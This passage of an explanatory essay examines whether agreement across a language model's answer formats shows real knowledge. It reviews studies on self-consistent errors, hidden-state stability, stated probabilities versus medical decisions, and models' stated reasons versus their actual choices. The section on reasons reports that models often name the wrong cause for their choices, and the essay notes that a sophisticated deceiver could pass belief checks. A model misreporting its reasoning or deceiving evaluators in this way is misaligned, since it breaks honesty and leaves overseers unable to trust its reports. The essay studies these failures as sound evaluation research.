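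The researchers compare the incomplete-reasoning test to medical advice that leaves out a crucial warning. We would then expect models that notice gaps in their reasoning to make fewer such mistakes, yet including this test strengthens the link between consistency and mistakes. A tendency to agree might explain this, since models that agree more readily may both say Yes more often and go along with a patient who suggests anxiety. This is a guess, but adding questions whose consistent answer is No would test whether some models tend to say Yes.

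So there is only weak evidence that consistent models make more mistakes. The more modest claim, that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, needs no statistics.

### A misconception that passes every consistency check

Suppose a model thinks "renewable" means "gives off no carbon dioxide":

| Channel | Question | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letter choice | Which is renewable: coal, nuclear power, firewood or natural gas? | Nuclear power |
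| Yes/no verdict | Is nuclear power renewable? | Yes |
| Free text | Name a renewable source other than sun, wind or water. | Nuclear power |
| Definition | What makes an energy source renewable? | It gives off no carbon dioxide |
| Application | A village burns wood from a forest that it replants. Is its supply renewable? | No |

All five answers agree with each other, but all five are wrong. The model would also pass a test that asked it to write an example of a renewable source and then judge that example. DeepSeek-R1 may have had a similar problem in the potemkin study, where it rarely contradicted itself but often misjudged other people's examples.

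Real models often repeat the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. On a set of science questions, larger models made fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but no fewer self-consistent ones. So as models improve, repeated sampling may miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

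A common way to detect errors is to measure how much a model's answers vary. This method separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors the AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, as expected, because these errors were chosen for their lack of variation. Probes trained on similar questions did better, at 0.75 to 0.86, so the hidden states still contained some evidence that the answer was wrong.

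Checking a second model helps more than drawing further samples from the first. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe of another model's hidden states raised the AUC to between 0.81 and 0.93. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from popular misconceptions in the training data or from biases that later training introduces. The small overlap counts somewhat against the first explanation, since both models were presumably trained on many of the same misconceptions, though the larger model may have been less prone to picking them up.

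These samples all came from one wording of each question, so the model might not have made some of the errors in another channel. The study shows how misleading repeated answers can be, and agreement across formats is a harder test.

### When the internal state stays the same

Testers can also check agreement inside a model. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's hidden states for a fact stay similar when the question changes. They tested 16 open-weight models on 2,592 facts and 1,819 maths problems. Each item had an original question and versions that changed its wording, format, context or language.

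They call their measure latent state stability. Take the fact that *Zoey 101* was a Nickelodeon series:

1. Record the hidden state just before the model begins its answer to each version, and average the states for each kind of change.
2. Subtract the movement that a change causes for all items. Translating a question moves every fact in much the same way, and this tells us nothing about *Zoey 101* in particular.
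3. Measure how far the fact still is from its position under the original question, and divide by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type.

If *D* is the result, summarised over the kinds of change and the last quarter of the layers, then:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

A fact that doesn't move scores 1. One that moves as far as the typical distance to another fact of its type scores 0.5. The second step matters a lot because the shared movement made up 93% to 96% of the total movement, measured in squared distance.

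To test whether stability predicts accuracy on a new kind of change, the researchers took the items a model had answered correctly in their original form. They held out one kind of change, calculated stability from the others, and then scored the model's answers to the held-out versions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 83.8% of the held-out versions correctly for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones.

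Another experiment helps explain why. While the model processed a reworded question, the researchers replaced one of its late hidden states with the state from the original question. The model then answered correctly 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the replacement came from another fact of the same type. These late states largely determine the answer, so if rewording barely changes the state, the answer will probably stay the same. Familiarity may also contribute, since a well-known fact is likely to have a more stable state and be easier to answer in any form.

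But stability favours the right answer only because the researchers began with items the model had got right. If they had begun with wrong answers, stable states would presumably have predicted more wrong answers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that consistently incorrect knowledge can score as stable. On the maths problems, Gemma-3-1B got about 2% right but had an average stability of 0.68, while the largest Qwen2.5 model got 76% right with a stability of 0.57. The maths stability scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers measured the state before the model had worked anything out. They may reflect how the model reads the problem more than what it knows about the solution.

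The internal measure also adds little to what a tester can learn from outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, an output-based predictor of failures had an AUC of 0.715. Adding stability raised the AUC to 0.717, and adding a second measure, of how facts of the same type are arranged relative to one another, brought it to 0.733.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Two wordings of a question are fairly similar tests, but stating a belief and acting on it are quite different tests. If a model says that a patient is probably ill and then decides to treat, the statement and the decision support each other better than two statements would. Herrmann and Levinstein propose a similar condition, that a belief must affect behaviour.

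Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical case. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers made no assumptions about how heavily each kind of mistake weighed in the model's choices, and allowed for some randomness in those choices.

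First, the stated probability should reflect all the relevant information the model used in its choice. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 20 of those 40 are ill but only 10 of the other 60 are, its choices contain information that "30%" leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should more often choose what makes more sense if the patient is ill.

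All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first check in a sensitive statistical test, but most of the failures were small. Adding the choice to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models, though in a few cases it didn't help. On the second check, nine combinations clearly passed and only one, Llama on fever cases, clearly failed.

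According to Yamin and colleagues, a rational agent that fails the first check must know more than it says. A language model could fail for a simpler reason. If its stated probability is a rounded or noisy report of an underlying estimate, any second reading of that estimate will add information, just as weighing a parcel twice is better than weighing it once. The model's choice could therefore add information without drawing on any separate knowledge.

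Passing the checks doesn't prove that a model holds the belief either. A model that stated random probabilities and made random choices would pass the first check, because its choices would contain no information about the patients. The researchers point out that a sophisticated deceiver could pass both checks.

### Can one belief explain sixteen answers?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, treats the probability a model states as just one noisy sign of its belief. Wilder also worked on the medical study. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's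 degree of belief in each case, as a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might have to act if the probability *p* was above one third, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking on average when:

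$$2p - (1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

For the most capable models, the single number ordered pairs of answers correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of this improvement over chance. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to the framing. They often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. The strongest models showed little of this.

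These results conflict less with the medical study than they might seem to. Yamin and colleagues asked whether the stated probability left anything out, while Smolin and Wilder asked how much it captured. A probability can omit something and still be a good summary, and both studies found that stronger models' probabilities were better summaries.

But the single number may not be a considered belief about the event. A model that judged kidney disease by age alone would give older patients higher probabilities, test more of them and bet that they were ill. One number per case would explain all 16 answers, even though the model was ignoring everything else in the patient's record. Estimating two numbers per case instead of one did not improve the researchers' predictions, but we would expect that result whether the model had a coherent belief or followed a crude rule.

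A model's belief can also change while it reasons. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability, about half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. If a tester asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, the two may disagree because the model reached different beliefs while reasoning.

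### Do the reasons match the choices?

A model might act consistently but give the wrong reason for what it does. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each model also named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers estimated the weight it gave each attribute from its choices in 400 problems, then tested these weights on 100 new problems.

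The weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the one with the most influence, according to the weights, only 61.0% of the time. Part of this gap is expected because, when the weights predict the wrong option, the attribute they identify favours the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. If the attributes never match in those cases, they match in about 76% of the correctly predicted choices.

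Even 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because an option often beats its rival on only one or two attributes. If the ratings were drawn evenly, a model that named one of its option's advantages at random would match around 60% of the time. So the models' reports of their reasons are somewhat informative but far from reliable.

The researchers also tested 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the one with the largest estimated influence. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated influence changed the model's choice 59% of the time, while removing the named one changed it 36% of the time. The estimated weights were therefore usually a better guide to the choice than the model's own explanation, although the named attribute often mattered too.

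A more consistent channel can be a worse guide to behaviour. Freedman and Toni asked the same models to rate how decisive each attribute was, then calculated a choice from the ratings. Across different orderings and repeated runs, pairs of calculated choices agreed 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the models' direct choices. But the most common calculated choice matched the prediction from the estimated weights for only 74% of problems, compared with 87% for the most common direct choice.

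### What agreement adds to a correct answer

Agreement across channels makes it less likely that the model was right by luck. A model that guesses has a one in eight chance of getting both a yes/no question and a four-option question right. Agreement also suggests that the model will give the same answer if the question is reworded, which matters to users. How much agreement adds to the evidence that the model knows the answer depends on what causes the model's errors.

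Imagine two yes/no channels that are each right 80% of the time:

| Source of the errors | How often the channels agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes in each channel | 68% | 94% |
| Half from a shared cause | 82% | 86% |
| All from a shared cause | 100% | 80% |

If two models are equally accurate, the one whose channels agree more often makes more errors that a second channel won't catch, so agreement between its channels is weaker evidence that it knows the answer. This may be the most useful way to understand the consistency dilemma. It is also why convergent validity requires methods that differ from each other.

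Channels may agree because they all draw on memorised text. A model that has read many times that solar power is renewable because sunlight doesn't run out can complete the sentence, pick the right letter in a multiple-choice question, accept the claim and recite the definition. This hardly counts against saying that the model knows a fact, since remembering something true and being able to use it in many ways is much of what we mean by knowing it. But it is a serious problem when the tests are meant to show that the model knows a concept, because the model could pass them in every channel without being able to handle a case that its training text doesn't cover.

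A shared bias can have the same effect, such as a habit of saying Yes or reliance on one crude cue like carbon dioxide or a patient's age. The tester can also introduce a shared cause. If one language model grades both the definitions and the applications, and it classifies nuclear power as renewable, it will mark that misconception as correct in both.

To distinguish these causes from understanding, a tester needs cases where they lead to different answers than understanding would. An unfamiliar energy source would expose a model that relies on memorised text. A mix of sources such as tidal power, firewood, nuclear power and coal would expose a model that tends to say Yes or one that judges sources by their carbon dioxide emissions, as long as the grader doesn't make the same mistake.
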